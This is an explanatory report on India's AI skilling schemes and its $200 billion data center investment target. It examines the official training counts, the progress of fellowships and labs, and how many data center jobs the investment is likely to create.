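# India's plan to retrain its workforce for AI, announced with the $200 billion data center target

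## What the minister announced in February 2026

India's plan to retrain its workforce for artificial intelligence (AI) is a collection of government training schemes, most of them run by two ministries. They range from doctoral fellowships to a free online course that takes four and a half hours. The government presents them together as its answer to the fear, shared by many countries, that AI will take over much of the work in software and other white-collar jobs. In India, this fear concerns a large IT services industry and a very young population. More than 65% of Indians are under 35, according to *India's Youth Dividend in the AI Era* (2026), an overview from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB).

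In an interview published on 17 February 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, told the Associated Press (AP) that India hoped for as much as $200 billion of investment in data centers over the next few years. He also said the country was expanding AI education.

### The interview

Vaishnaw answered the AP by email while his ministry was hosting the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026) is mostly about money, chips and AI models, with two sentences on training. In the first, Roy writes that the government is "betting on reskilling its workforce" as concern grows about white-collar and technology jobs. Roy does not attribute this to anyone, so the framing is the reporter's. In the second, Roy paraphrases the minister as saying that New Delhi is scaling up AI education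 across universities, skilling programs and online platforms to build a large pool of people ready to work with AI.

Neither sentence quotes the minister directly, and the $200 billion figure is also a paraphrase. ThePrint's *India to attract investments worth $200 billion in data centres* (2026) quoted him at a press briefing the same day as hoping for investment across every layer of the AI industry. The remarks Roy does quote are about other subjects, such as access to AI, which "must remain widely accessible", and India's future as a provider of AI services. The training and the data centers are both part of one sales pitch for India, but Roy does not link them or suggest that the trainees will work in the data centers.

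The article names no training program, budget, number of people or deadline, so "plan" overstates what Vaishnaw described, which was a set of existing schemes. According to PIB's overview, published two days later, the online learning platform FutureSkills Prime already had 2.53 million registered learners, and a set of AI courses for schools had enrolled 134,000 pupils and teachers by December 2025. The overview also lists some newer items from that year's national budget, including a proposed standing committee to assess how AI affects jobs and the skills that employers need.

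### What he said elsewhere that week

At the summit, Vaishnaw had many other chances to talk about training. According to Digital India's *Archive Press Releases* (2026), it ran from 16 to 21 February and about 600,000 people attended in person. One of the seven discussion themes, "Human Capital", was about building an equitable system of AI reskilling, according to PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026).

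The minister gave his fullest account at the press briefing on 17 February. He said work was under way to reskill and upskill the existing workforce, create a new supply of talent, and prepare future generations for new technologies. Dataquest's *India to add 20,000 GPUs beyond existing 38,000 to strengthen national AI* adds that the government was now using a three-year-old "Future Skills programme" for AI reskilling. It also reports that the education ministry was revising course curricula with the All India Council for Technical Education (AICTE), which regulates engineering and other technical colleges.

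Vaishnaw also asked Indian IT companies, whose shares were falling on fears of AI, to reskill and upskill their existing staff, according to telecomlive's *Vaishnaw urges IT firms to reskill workforce amid AI-driven market concerns*. Business Today's *AI will disrupt but also create massive opportunity for India's IT industry* (2026) reports that he had made much the same case on 9 February, after several discussions with the heads of large IT firms, and had said that "the software industry will change forever". S. Krishnan, his ministry's top civil servant, was calmer, telling the summit on its first day that AI was unlikely to do major harm to employment, according to Deccan Herald's *Policymakers and industry leaders urge employees to focus on reskilling* (2026).

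The best source for the minister's own words on retraining is his welcome address of 19 February. He said the government was conscious of the challenges facing the IT industry and was "working with the industry and academia to upskill, reskill" and build a new talent pipeline, as quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Working to Upskill, Reskill It Talent Amid AI Challenges*. The AP paraphrased him fairly, but his own words are no more specific.

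The numbers the minister did give were counts of institutions. telecomlive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* reports that he listed a skilling program in over 100 colleges among the achievements of the national AI program's first phase. That figure doesn't show how many students take the course, or for how long. Before the summit, he had promised AI training facilities for 500 universities, modeled on the digital and telecom labs that about 350 already had, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit to Announce AI Model Launch, Infra for 500 Universities*.

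The February announcement gave no target for the number of people to train, but on 6 January Vaishnaw had launched a program to give AI skills to "ten lakh" young people and small entrepreneurs within a year, according to News On AIR's *Mega skilling drive launched to provide AI knowledge to 10 lakh youth* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Rolls out Nationwide AI Skilling Drive to Train One Million Youth* gives the same target as one million. Indian officials count in lakh (100,000) and crore (100 lakh, or 10 million), and place commas accordingly, so 844,925 is written 8,44,925. The units are easy to confuse. In August, the prime minister, Narendra Modi, pledged to train "one crore" young people in AI within a year, ten times the January target, as The Pioneer's *Modi unveils AI skilling push for one crore youth* (2026) reported.

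The minister returned to the subject after the summit. In October he said a proposed national AI framework would cover skilling as well as safety and security, and he promised a draft paper within 30 days, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). The paper was overdue on 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

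### Who runs what

Vaishnaw speaks for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY, or the IT ministry), which is responsible for the national AI program and a short public course called YUVA AI for ALL. The ministry also runs FutureSkills Prime with NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies.

A different ministry, the Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship (MSDE, or the skills ministry), handles most job training. Its umbrella program is the Skill India Mission. PIB's July overview, *Empowering India's Skill Ecosystem* (2026), lists the main schemes under it: short job courses under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), apprenticeships, community training for school dropouts and new literates, and longer trade courses at Industrial Training Institutes (ITIs), the vocational colleges for trades such as electrician and fitter. The skills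 ministry's program also includes SOAR (Skilling for AI Readiness), the AI courses for school classes 6 to 12 and for teachers, with Microsoft, HCL Technologies and NASSCOM as partners.

The education ministry is responsible for school and university curricula. NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, has a smaller role. PIB's July overview mentions it only because its platform for women entrepreneurs is a partner in one of the skills ministry's programs. So when the IT minister says that India is scaling up AI education, he is partly describing work that other ministries direct and pay for.

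The national AI program is the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 103.7 billion rupees) over five years. A division called IndiaAI, inside the state-owned Digital India Corporation, carries it out. PMINDIA, the prime minister's official website, sets out seven parts:

- **Compute Capacity:** at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, for startups and researchers to share.
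- **Innovation Centre:** the development of Indian AI models.
- **Datasets Platform:** a single point of access to non-personal data.
- **Application Development Initiative:** AI tools for problems that ministries and state departments put forward.
- **FutureSkills:** more AI courses at undergraduate, master's and doctoral level, and teaching labs in smaller cities.
- **Startup Financing:** easier access to funding for AI companies.
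- **Safe & Trusted AI:** tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible use.

Only one of the program's seven parts is mainly about training people. More than 38,000 GPUs were in place by the time of the summit, well above the original goal. The main results the government reported in August 2026 were 20 Indian model proposals chosen for support and 237 projects given subsidized computing, according to the news agency ANI in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

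On 17 February, Vaishnaw spoke of a three-year-old "Future Skills programme" that the government was turning to AI reskilling. He probably meant FutureSkills Prime, the online platform that the IT ministry shares with NASSCOM, rather than the FutureSkills pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, which pays for fellowships, courses and labs and was then less than two years old.

### Skilling, upskilling and reskilling

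Indian officials tend to use the terms skilling, upskilling and reskilling together. Skilling means training someone for work, usually a first job. Upskilling deepens the skills a worker already uses, and reskilling prepares a worker for a different job. For a software tester, the course that got her the job was skilling. Learning to run her tests with an AI tool would be upskilling, and training as a network technician because her employer stopped hiring testers would be reskilling.

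The distinction matters because reskilling is the hardest of the three and the one promised in the AP article. It has to reach adults with salaries and families, and it succeeds only when they hold a different job. The chapter "Upskilling and Re-Skilling the Workforce" in PIB's July overview defines neither term, and the schemes it covers include trade courses at ITIs and the classes for school dropouts. Those may be good schemes, but much of what they do is skilling by the definitions above.

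### Four activities under one name

The schemes fall into four activities, grouped by whom they train and for what. The student figure below comes from PIB's February overview, and the other three figures come from its July overview.

| Activity | Main scheme | Who runs it | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating AI specialists | Fellowships under the FutureSkills pillar | IT ministry | 13,500 students (December 2025) |
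| Certifying job seekers | PMKVY 4.0, the scheme's current phase | Skills ministry | 2.817 million (28.17 lakh) trained (June 2026) |
| Retraining people in work | FutureSkills Prime, besides companies' own training | IT ministry and NASSCOM | Over 3.3 million (33 lakh) registered users (July 2026) |
| Introducing the public to AI | YUVA AI for ALL | IT ministry | 8.527 million (85.27 lakh) enrolled (July 2026) |

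The last column changes its verb from row to row. Four imagined people show how much hangs on that.

Kavya is writing a doctorate on speech recognition for Indian languages, with a fellowship from the IndiaAI Mission. She will take years to finish, and she counts as one person in the scheme's total. She may later build models or teach other specialists. Ten thousand more researchers like her would greatly change Indian research but would not directly help an office worker whose job is disappearing.

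The 2.817 million figure counts people trained under PMKVY. It doesn't show how many passed the assessment (certified) or had a job afterwards (placed). It also doesn't show how many learned anything about AI, because PMKVY covers 36 sectors, including leather, apparel and construction, and a trainee may have taken a course in sewing.

Deepa, the software tester, is now 38 and is the kind of worker people mean when they talk about disrupted white-collar jobs. If she signs up to FutureSkills Prime, the platform's total rises by one before she has opened a lesson. It would also rise by one for a student, because the published figure does not separate people in work from anyone else. If her employer instead retrains her in-house, as Vaishnaw asked, the plan will have worked as he hoped, but she might not appear in any of the four counts.

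Mohan, a shopkeeper, takes YUVA AI for ALL on his phone over a weekend. If he completes it, he gets a government certificate and may well be better at spotting a fake video or writing to a supplier. The course was built for people like him, who don't intend to change jobs. Its 8.527 million enrollments are a measure of interest in AI, but they are almost no help in judging Deepa's chances of finding other work.

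The four counts add up to about 14.7 million, but some people may be counted more than once. YUVA AI for ALL is available on FutureSkills Prime, so if Deepa tries the short course there, she can be counted in both totals. The sum also counts Mohan's weekend the same as Kavya's doctorate. Even courses with AI in the name vary widely in length. AI Careers for Women, a program for women in rural colleges, takes 320 hours, about 70 times as long as YUVA AI for ALL. It had reached a little over 10,000 students by July.

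## The $200 billion target and the jobs data centers create

The $200 billion is money the government hopes companies will spend in India. The data centers would need people to build and run them, and the training schemes may be partly intended to supply those workers, though Vaishnaw didn't argue this outright. The schemes can do so only if the money arrives and creates a lot of jobs, the jobs require skills that the schemes teach, and the trainees can get those jobs.

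### What the figure counts

Reports of the minister's remarks differ on what the companies would pay for. Roy describes investment in data centers, the buildings full of servers that store data and run AI models. Kariappa (2026), in *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments*, describes AI investment of every kind, including hardware, energy and software. ThePrint's headline is about data centers, but in the sentence it quotes, Vaishnaw hoped for investments that "would span all five layers of the AI stack". These layers are the applications people use, the AI models behind them, the chips that run the models, the infrastructure that houses the chips, and the energy that powers everything.

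His own words are the best evidence, and on 17 February they favored the wider reading, in which the $200 billion covers more than data centers. Ten days earlier, though, at an event held by the chipmaker Qualcomm, he was talking about data centers when he said he expected investment to pass $200 billion, according to ANI's *Data centres to be major pillar of India's growth journey* (2026). He seems to have used the same number for data centers and for the wider total. The difference matters for jobs because a software company with a billion dollars to spend usually hires far more people than a data center that costs the same. Kariappa's account includes about $17 billion of venture capital for startups, AI models and applications, which would not be counted as data center investment.

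The timeframe is just as unclear. At the Qualcomm event, Vaishnaw expected the money "in the coming months". The timeframe was two years at the summit briefing and "the next few years" in Roy's article. In October, the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, cited the same $200 billion over seven to eight years, according to press reports collected in EconoTimes' *India’s Goyal Cites $200 Billion in Data Center Investment Potential* (2026). The annual investment would be $100 billion if spread over two years and $25 billion if spread over eight.

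Descriptions of the $200 billion also changed. In August, The New Indian Express' *Goyal pitches India as data centre hub during Japan visit* (2026) called the money "commitments". A week later, IANS's *Govt expects $200 billion investment potential in India’s data centre industry* (2026) described it as something the government "expects", and by October it was "potential". The total stayed the same for eight months while its deadline moved by years, so it does not measure progress.

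ThePrint reports that in December 2025 the consulting firm KPMG put the capacity of India's data centers at just over 1 gigawatt and cited industry analysts who expected more than 8 gigawatts by 2030. That growth would take over $30 billion of capital spending. Google alone has pledged half as much for a single hub, so KPMG was probably counting buildings, power and cooling but not the AI chips, which are usually the largest cost. India imports nearly all of those chips, so even if the full $200 billion were invested, a good part of it would pay for work done in other countries.

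### Committed, announced and hoped for

Vaishnaw broke the total down in February, but reports of the breakdown differ. ANI quotes him as saying at the Qualcomm event that "we have committed 70 billion dollars in investments" and that with other announcements "the total is about 90 billion dollars". Kariappa, writing eleven days later, reports about $70 billion committed and another $90 billion or so announced, which makes about $160 billion. The part of the $200 billion target that was neither committed nor announced was therefore about $110 billion by ANI's account and about $40 billion by Kariappa's.

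The summit had begun by then, so companies may have announced a great deal in between. Alternatively, someone may have turned "a total of 90" into "another 90". ANI's version is stronger in that it is a direct quotation, but the opening of the same story describes the $70 billion as "invested so far" rather than "committed", which would mean that companies had already spent it.

Roy lists three pledges by American companies as part of the total:

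| Company | Pledge | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $15 billion | Five years from October 2025 | Its first AI hub in India |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Four years from December 2025 | Cloud and AI infrastructure |
| Amazon | $35 billion | By 2030 | Expanding its business, especially AI-driven digitization |

The three pledges total $67.5 billion, close to the $70 billion Vaishnaw called committed, although neither Roy nor ANI equates the two. All three run well beyond two years, so if the target covers two years, it must be more about promises than spending. Amazon's $35 billion pledge is the largest and the vaguest, and some of it may go into warehouses for the company's big online shop in India. Microsoft's plan to invest about $50 billion in emerging markets, which Kariappa mentions, presumably includes its $17.5 billion for India, so anyone adding up headlines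 could count that money twice.

By December 2026, companies had promised much more than they had built. *Data Centers Dominate India's ₹19.14 Trillion Private Investment Pipeline* (2026), from the trade site Compute Forecast, ranks data centers first among private investment plans in November, but doesn't make clear whether the 19.14 trillion rupees of planned investment is for data centers alone.

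By the end of August, Google had started building its hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city in the southeastern state of Andhra Pradesh, according to Satya's *Google In Vizag* (2026). The state's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, has said it will open on 15 August 2028, according to Aruna's *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (2026). Local opposition could slow later projects. Activists want a moratorium on new data centers across the state until there is more evidence about their effects, according to Gulf News' *Why Google’s massive $15b AI data centre in India has sparked protests* (2026).

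AI shares fell sharply that autumn, and investors began to doubt how long the spending on data centers would last. Some companies still announced new investments in India. On 20 November the data center operator CtrlS agreed to invest over $1 billion in the northern state of Bihar (Deccan Chronicle, *CtrlS to Invest Over $1 Billion in Major Bihar Data Centre Project*, 2026). On 1 December Google added an assembly plant and a logistics center to its plans for Visakhapatnam. These two announcements don't show whether the fall in share prices affected investment in India, because companies publicize new sites but seldom delays, and much of the money in the big pledges isn't due for years.

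### How many jobs a data center creates

A data center takes far more people to build than to run. In the interview that Gulf News published, Alexander Smith, Google's head of infrastructure and energy for the Asia-Pacific region, said the company's data centers take three to five years to build on average and employ about 4,200 workers a year during construction. Once open, he said, a site typically has "hundreds of specialist on-site roles" and should run for at least 20 years.

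The member of parliament for Visakhapatnam, known as Bharat, estimates that Google's hub will create a few hundred permanent jobs, or perhaps 1,000 (Kumar, 2026, *Vizag MP Bharat On Why Google’s AI Hub Will Create Fewer Jobs*). Bharat defends the project, so he has little reason to understate the number. The state government similarly expects another data center nearby, which will cost about 314 billion rupees, to employ up to 1,000 people (Business Standard, 2026, *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam*).

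Google's site has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, so 1,000 jobs would be one job per megawatt. At that rate, India would gain roughly 7,000 permanent jobs by 2030 if it adds the 7 gigawatts or so in the forecast KPMG cited.

An estimate based on investment is higher. Google's pledge comes to $15 million per job, and the neighboring project comes to about $3.5 million, at 90 rupees to the dollar. At those rates, $200 billion would create between 13,000 and 57,000 permanent jobs. Smaller data centers probably need more staff per megawatt than Google's, and not all of the $200 billion would go into data centers, so the estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or three. But even 57,000 jobs would equal only about 2% of the 2.8 million people trained under PMKVY 4.0.

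Smith also said that Google supports nine jobs in the surrounding community for every job inside a data center. If that ratio is right, the upper estimate rises to about 570,000. The figure is Google's own, and Smith gave it without a breakdown when asked whether local people would benefit. Multipliers of this kind usually include jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where staff spend their wages. These are real jobs, but some of them, such as restaurant cook, don't require an AI certificate.

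Factories that supply data centers may be a better source of work than the data centers themselves. In June Vaishnaw opened a plant in Pune where the American manufacturer Jabil will make data center components. Electronics manufacturing already employs around 1.2 million people in India, according to ANI's *AI Data Centres* (2026). Most of those jobs don't come from data centers, since much of the industry makes phones, but data centers add to the demand for its products.

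### Which skills the jobs need

Much of the permanent work at a data center has little to do with AI, because servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat and their owners want them to run day and night. Electricians maintain the power supply, batteries and backup generators. Cooling technicians keep the servers from overheating, network technicians handle the cables and switches, and guards control who gets in. A few engineers manage the servers. During construction, the site also needs masons, welders and many more electricians.

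Of the four activities in the government's plan, job training comes closest to preparing people for data center jobs. An electrician from an ITI could move into a data center after some further training on high-voltage and backup systems, and PMKVY's courses include construction. The short AI courses don't prepare people for this work. Mohan, the shopkeeper who took YUVA AI for ALL, has learned something about using AI, but neither that course nor Kavya's doctorate teaches how to repair a chiller.

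Data centers hire network technicians, so retraining as one would be a sensible move for Deepa, the software tester. But she would be competing for one of a few hundred posts at Google's hub, and only some of those would be in her new trade. If she lives in Bengaluru or Pune, she would also have to move her family to Visakhapatnam, where the first phase doesn't open until 2028. A young electrician who already lives nearby would have a much better chance of getting a job there.

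### Visakhapatnam

If data center investment creates jobs for retrained workers anywhere in India, it should do so in Vizag, in the state of Andhra Pradesh. Google plans three campuses there, as Dhruvaraj reports in *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (2026). A joint venture of India's Reliance Industries, Canada's Brookfield and the American firm Digital Realty is putting $11 billion into another AI data center in the city, according to Arab News' *India plans AI ‘data city’ on staggering scale* (2026). Nara Lokesh, the state's IT minister, describes a "data city" with a 100-kilometer radius. He also counts $175 billion of investment agreements across 760 projects in the state, which is a reason to be wary of both that figure and the national data center target, since the two are nearly as large as each other.

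Visakhapatnam also has the first group of ITIs to be upgraded under PM-SETU (Pradhan Mantri Skilling and Employability Transformation through Upgraded ITIs). The government launched this scheme in 2025 to modernize 1,000 of its ITIs and train 2 million young people over five years. According to PIB, the institutes will work in clusters, with 200 "hubs" sharing equipment and expertise with 800 "spokes". A company leads each cluster. The total outlay is 600 billion rupees.

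In May 2026 the scheme's steering committee approved the country's first plan, for Visakhapatnam, according to News On AIR's *NSC Approves First Strategic Investment Plan for Visakhapatnam ITI Cluster Under PM-SETU* (2026). The partners signed the shareholders' agreement on 12 October. Jagran Josh's *Andhra Pradesh* (2026) lists the cluster's four colleges. Two are in Visakhapatnam: the hub, which is the old Government ITI in the Kancharapalem district, and one spoke, the Government ITI for girls on the city's industrial estate. The other two spokes are in the separate towns of Bobbili and Narsipatnam.

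The upgrade will cost 200 crore rupees (2 billion rupees) and has yet to happen. In July, PIB called Andhra Pradesh the first state to "operationalise" the scheme, though the cluster then had an approved plan but no signed agreement. *Vizag to Get Country’s First Modernised ITI Cluster Under PM-SETU* (2026), published in Deccan Chronicle on 25 November, still described the upgrade in the future tense.

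The steelmaker AM/NS India, a joint venture of ArcelorMittal and Nippon Steel, will own 51% of the company that runs the cluster, and the central and state governments will own 24.5% each, according to Prokerala's *Nine ITIs to be modernised under PM-SETU investment plan* (2026). Neither Google nor any other data center company will have a share. The academic partner, the New Age Makers' Institute of Technology (NAMTECH), will help revise the curriculum and train the teachers. The skills ministry promises new workshops, more hands-on practice and "industry-relevant and emerging technology trades", but it doesn't name the trades. They could include data center work, but with a steelmaker in control, courses for steelworks and factories seem more likely.

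That is a sensible choice for the region. In its economic plan for greater Visakhapatnam, the Andhra Pradesh government aims for 2 to 2.4 million new jobs by the 2032 financial year. It expects 600,000 to 700,000 of them to come from manufacturing near the port, and steel is the first of the established industries it wants to expand. Google's permanent jobs are very few by comparison. Some of the cluster's graduates may still work at Google, because steelworks and data centers both need people who can work safely with heavy electrical equipment.

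PM-SETU's partners in other states are a similar mix, including the industrial group Jindal and the healthcare trainer Apollo Med-Skills, according to Odisha Diary's *Jindal, ArcelorMittal, Apollo Med-Skills among partners who come forward* (2026). The scheme covers vocational training for industry in general and would make sense even if no more data centers were built.

Google is also paying for training. It is setting up centers with Bal Bharti Academy to prepare disadvantaged young people in Visakhapatnam and neighboring Anakapalli for electrical, construction and hospitality jobs, as India Education Diary's *Bal Bharti Academy and Google Partner on Skilled Trades Training and Jobs* (2026) reported in November. The electrical and construction courses teach skills that data centers need.

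The company also supports a program for women with small businesses, such as weavers, tailors and potters, in areas that include the village where it is building. The program covers digital payments, bank accounts and business registration. It reached 1,200 women between August and late November, and the target is 10,000 by July 2027, according to Yo! Vizag's *Google Skilling Programmes Reach Vizag, Anakapalli* (2026). The program may help these women earn a lot more from their businesses, but it doesn't lead to data center jobs.

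In December Google added a third kind of course, on running solar plants and battery storage. These courses came with the plan for the assembly plant, where workers will put together complete racks of AI chips with their cooling and networking, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). So the company building the data center is providing the training that best fits it, and very little of that training is about AI.

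### Cheaper computing and new services

People who believe the investment will create jobs can argue that counting data center staff is the wrong measure. In their view, data centers give Indian companies plentiful computing power, the companies use it to build AI services, and those services create the jobs.

Vaishnaw made this case on 7 February, when he said that startups were "very keen on having more computing facilities available in our country" and would use them to serve the world. Bharat makes a similar case for Visakhapatnam, arguing that Google's presence draws other large companies to the city. According to Dhruvaraj, Google's hub is meant to support AI applications and Indian-language tools. Kariappa quotes the investor Vinod Khosla as saying that IT and outsourcing jobs would disappear within five years and that India's 250 million young people "have to export AI-based services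 now".

The 237 projects with subsidized computing are some evidence for the first step, since they show that Indian researchers and startups want computing when the state pays part of the bill. We can infer little from them about private data centers, whose owners will charge as much as customers will pay and can sell to anyone. ThePrint reports that Modi has invited "the whole world's data to reside in India". If a bank in Singapore rents servers in Visakhapatnam, the rent goes to the data center's owner and no Indian startup benefits.

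Many Indian startups already rent servers abroad. Servers in India make services respond faster and make it easier to keep sensitive records in the country, which would matter a good deal to a company that transcribes doctors' notes in Telugu. For many other startups, price matters more than location, and more supply in India may or may not lower it.

The step from new services to new jobs is the weakest part of the argument. AI services can grow very large with few employees, and cheaper computing also makes it cheaper for IT companies to automate the work Deepa does now. Khosla forecasts that jobs will disappear and that new services might replace them, but he doesn't estimate how many people those services would employ.

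Still, this is a better argument than the one about jobs inside the data centers, and it implies a different kind of training. A startup that transcribes doctors' notes needs people who can build and test speech models. They are much closer to Kavya than to Mohan, and training them takes years.

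## Educating AI specialists under the IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission pays for people like Kavya through its FutureSkills pillar, which has about 8.5% of the mission's money, according to MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). The pillar aims to provide 13,500 fellowships for students who work on AI, 570 teaching labs (mostly in smaller cities), and more AI courses in universities, though it sets no number for the courses. By the end of July 2026, the mission had awarded 686 fellowships and opened about 30 labs, roughly 5% of each target.

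### Fellowships promised and awarded

In July 2025 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament that the goal was 13,500 fellowships, with 8,000 for undergraduates, 5,000 for postgraduates and 500 for PhD students. Just over 200 students had fellowships at the time, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI approves 27 data labs in tier 2 and 3 cities*.

Within months, officials were describing the target as if it had been met. In December, PIB wrote that the government "is supporting" 500 PhD scholars, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. The ministry, in a release quoted in The Tribune's *In less than 24 months India AI Mission has set up a foundation*, claimed "more than" 8,000 undergraduates. The 13,500 students in PIB's February overview are the sum of these targets, not a count of fellows.

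The real count came from Prasada on 29 July 2026. He told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that students at 178 institutions had received 686 fellowships, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). Sachdeva, in a policy update for the Indian think tank IMPRI, gives a breakdown from the fellowship portal that seems to date from about the same time:

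| Level | Target | Fellows | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | 8,000 | 288 | 3.6% |
| Postgraduate | 5,000 | 145 | 2.9% |
| PhD | 500 | 228 | 45.6% |

These add up to 661, but Sachdeva gives the total as 680. Students on dual-degree courses, who have their own category, may account for the gap.

Only the PhD fellowships are anywhere near their target. The bachelor's and master's fellowships have fallen short even of an earlier, much smaller plan. In December 2024 the ministry told Parliament that it was awarding fellowships to 400 bachelor's and 500 master's students in engineering every year, according to MeitY's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024). More than 18 months later, the total at each level was still below one year's quota. IndiaAI would have to find nearly 5,000 new fellows a year to award the remaining 12,800 or so fellowships before the five-year mission ends in March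 2029.

Take-up also varies widely by state. Tamil Nadu has about 5% of India's population but 162 of the 686 fellowships, including a third of those for undergraduates (96). Its many engineering colleges probably do more than most to get their students to apply. If the whole country had fellows at Tamil Nadu's rate, there would be about 3,000, still less than a quarter of the target.

### Who qualifies and what they get

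The IndiaAI Fellowship gives undergraduates up to 100,000 rupees (1 lakh) and postgraduates up to 200,000 rupees (2 lakh) toward an AI project. The money comes in installments that depend partly on the project's progress, according to Jagran Josh's *IndiaAI Fellowship 2026 Registration Begins for UG, PG Students and PhD Scholars* (2026). Seven computer science students at Chandigarh University received 100,000 rupees each for projects in areas such as disaster response and traffic management, according to Skill Outlook's *7 Chandigarh University Students Win Prestigious IndiaAI Fellowship* (2026).

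A PhD fellowship pays 70,000 to 80,000 rupees a month for up to five years, plus 200,000 rupees a year for research, according to TCE's *India AI Fellowship*, a page from an engineering college in Tamil Nadu. Over five years this comes to 5.2 to 5.8 million rupees, more than 50 times what an undergraduate gets. The IT ministry's older doctoral scheme pays only 38,750 to 43,750 rupees a month, according to IIT Hyderabad's *Visvesvaraya PhD Scheme*. The higher pay may be one reason the PhD fellowships have done best.

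The rules were much stricter in 2024, when the scheme began. IndiaAI asked each of the top 50 institutions in the government's national ranking to nominate 10 bachelor's and 10 master's students, all in engineering, according to Outlook Business' *MeitY Invites Nominations for AI Fellowships from Premier Institutes Under IndiaAI Mission*. In September 2025 the government opened the fellowships to students of any subject, including medicine, law and commerce, according to PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025). Sachdeva writes that only the top 50 institutions qualify, but that can't still be true if 178 institutions have fellows.

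To qualify for an IndiaAI Fellowship in 2026–27, an undergraduate must be an Indian citizen in the final year of full-time study and be doing a project on AI or a related subject. Business Standard's *What is IndiaAI Fellowship?* (2026) also lists a grade average of at least 7 out of 10 in the last completed semester and at least three full-time courses in AI as requirements. Postgraduates can apply in any of their first three semesters. Students now apply through an online portal, and undergraduates need a letter of endorsement from a supervisor or the head of their department or college.

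In the first round, the criteria for choosing among eligible students included the relevance of the research proposal, according to Northeast Herald's *IndiaAI invites nominations for fellowship program targeting AI researchers and students*. PhD fellows instead enter through institutes that agree to take new doctoral students in AI. These students must have no other scholarship or salary when they enroll.

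The fellowships are open to students of other subjects, but the three-course rule keeps many of them from qualifying. A law student may apply in principle, but probably very few law colleges teach three full-time AI courses. A student at a small engineering college has the same problem if nobody there can teach the courses. The fellowships therefore depend on the mission's vaguest goal, which is to get more AI courses into universities.

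### Labs approved and labs running

The target for labs has grown much faster than the number of labs. IndiaAI originally planned 200 in ITIs and polytechnics. In September 2025 Vaishnaw announced more than 500, according to IANS's *Govt to develop 500 data labs across nation under 'India AI Mission'*. The plan is now for 570, of which 27 are at centers of the National Institute of Electronics and Information Technology (NIELIT), a training body under the IT ministry, and 543 are for ITIs and polytechnics, according to Skill Reporter's *543 AI Labs To Be Established in ITIs and Polytechnics*.

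The government had approved 174 ITIs and polytechnics for labs by December 2025, and all 543 by July 2026. But it reported 27 established labs both in December and on 22 July, when Vaishnaw answered a question in Parliament, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). A week later, Prasada described the 543 as approved "for establishment", meaning they were still planned.

Some official documents count 31 labs, four more than the 27 planned at NIELIT centers. IndiaAI set up three of the extra labs with the chipmaker Intel in Mokokchung, Mhow and Mohali, according to IMPRI's *IndiaAI Data Labs Network*. The fourth may be a lab that the ministry built in Delhi in 2024 as a model for the rest. Sachdeva compares the 31 with the 27 and concludes that the labs are ahead of target, but compared with the full 570, they are about as far behind as the fellowships.

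Each NIELIT lab can receive up to 6.898 million rupees (68.98 lakh) over three years. The labs are supposed to provide AI tools, real datasets and "industry-grade infrastructure", but official descriptions include little detail about the computers. IndiaAI lists a 90-hour introduction to AI and three 120-hour courses on data science, data annotation and data curation. The annotation and curation courses use Python, the programming language most people in AI work with.

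Data annotation means labeling examples for an AI model to learn from, such as marking every pedestrian in a set of street photos. Data curation means collecting, cleaning and organizing the examples. All four courses are below degree level, at level 3.5 on the eight-level scale of India's national qualifications framework.

The lab in Kurukshetra, a city north of Delhi, takes 20 people at a time for about seven weeks and aims to train 400 over three years, according to NIELIT's *IndiaAI Project*. Its courses are free and in person, and places go to whoever applies first. NIELIT's *India AI Labs* gives a target of 10,800 trainees for all 27 labs, an average of 400 each. If a lab receives its full grant and fills every place, the grant comes to about 17,000 rupees per trainee.

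The results so far are modest. According to figures Sachdeva took from IndiaAI's website, 5,544 people had registered for the two data courses, 3,161 had completed training and 1,249 had earned a certificate. Certificate holders were about 23% of those who registered and about 40% of those who completed the training. Some of the others were presumably still studying or waiting for their assessment. At the Gorakhpur lab, NIELIT reports that 34 people completed one AI course and 19 completed another. These figures don't include how many trainees found jobs.

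If the other 543 labs open and each trains as many people as a NIELIT lab, the network could teach about 228,000 people in three years. That is far more than the fellowships could reach, but these people wouldn't be AI specialists. A 120-hour certificate in annotation qualifies someone for entry-level data work, which may not be a safe career because AI models can now do much of the simpler labeling. The labs share a budget with Kavya's fellowship, but they are more like the skills ministry's job training than like her doctorate.

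### University courses and the "over 100 colleges"

The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Mission* gives the official aim for universities as "expanding AI education across academic levels". The aim doesn't specify a number of courses, universities or students, so nobody can measure progress toward it. The IndiaAI Mission also has limited power over this, because the education ministry, the regulators and the universities are responsible for curricula. PIB reported in July 2026 that AI courses for agriculture, healthcare, manufacturing and education were under way, but these are vocational certificate courses, not degree courses.

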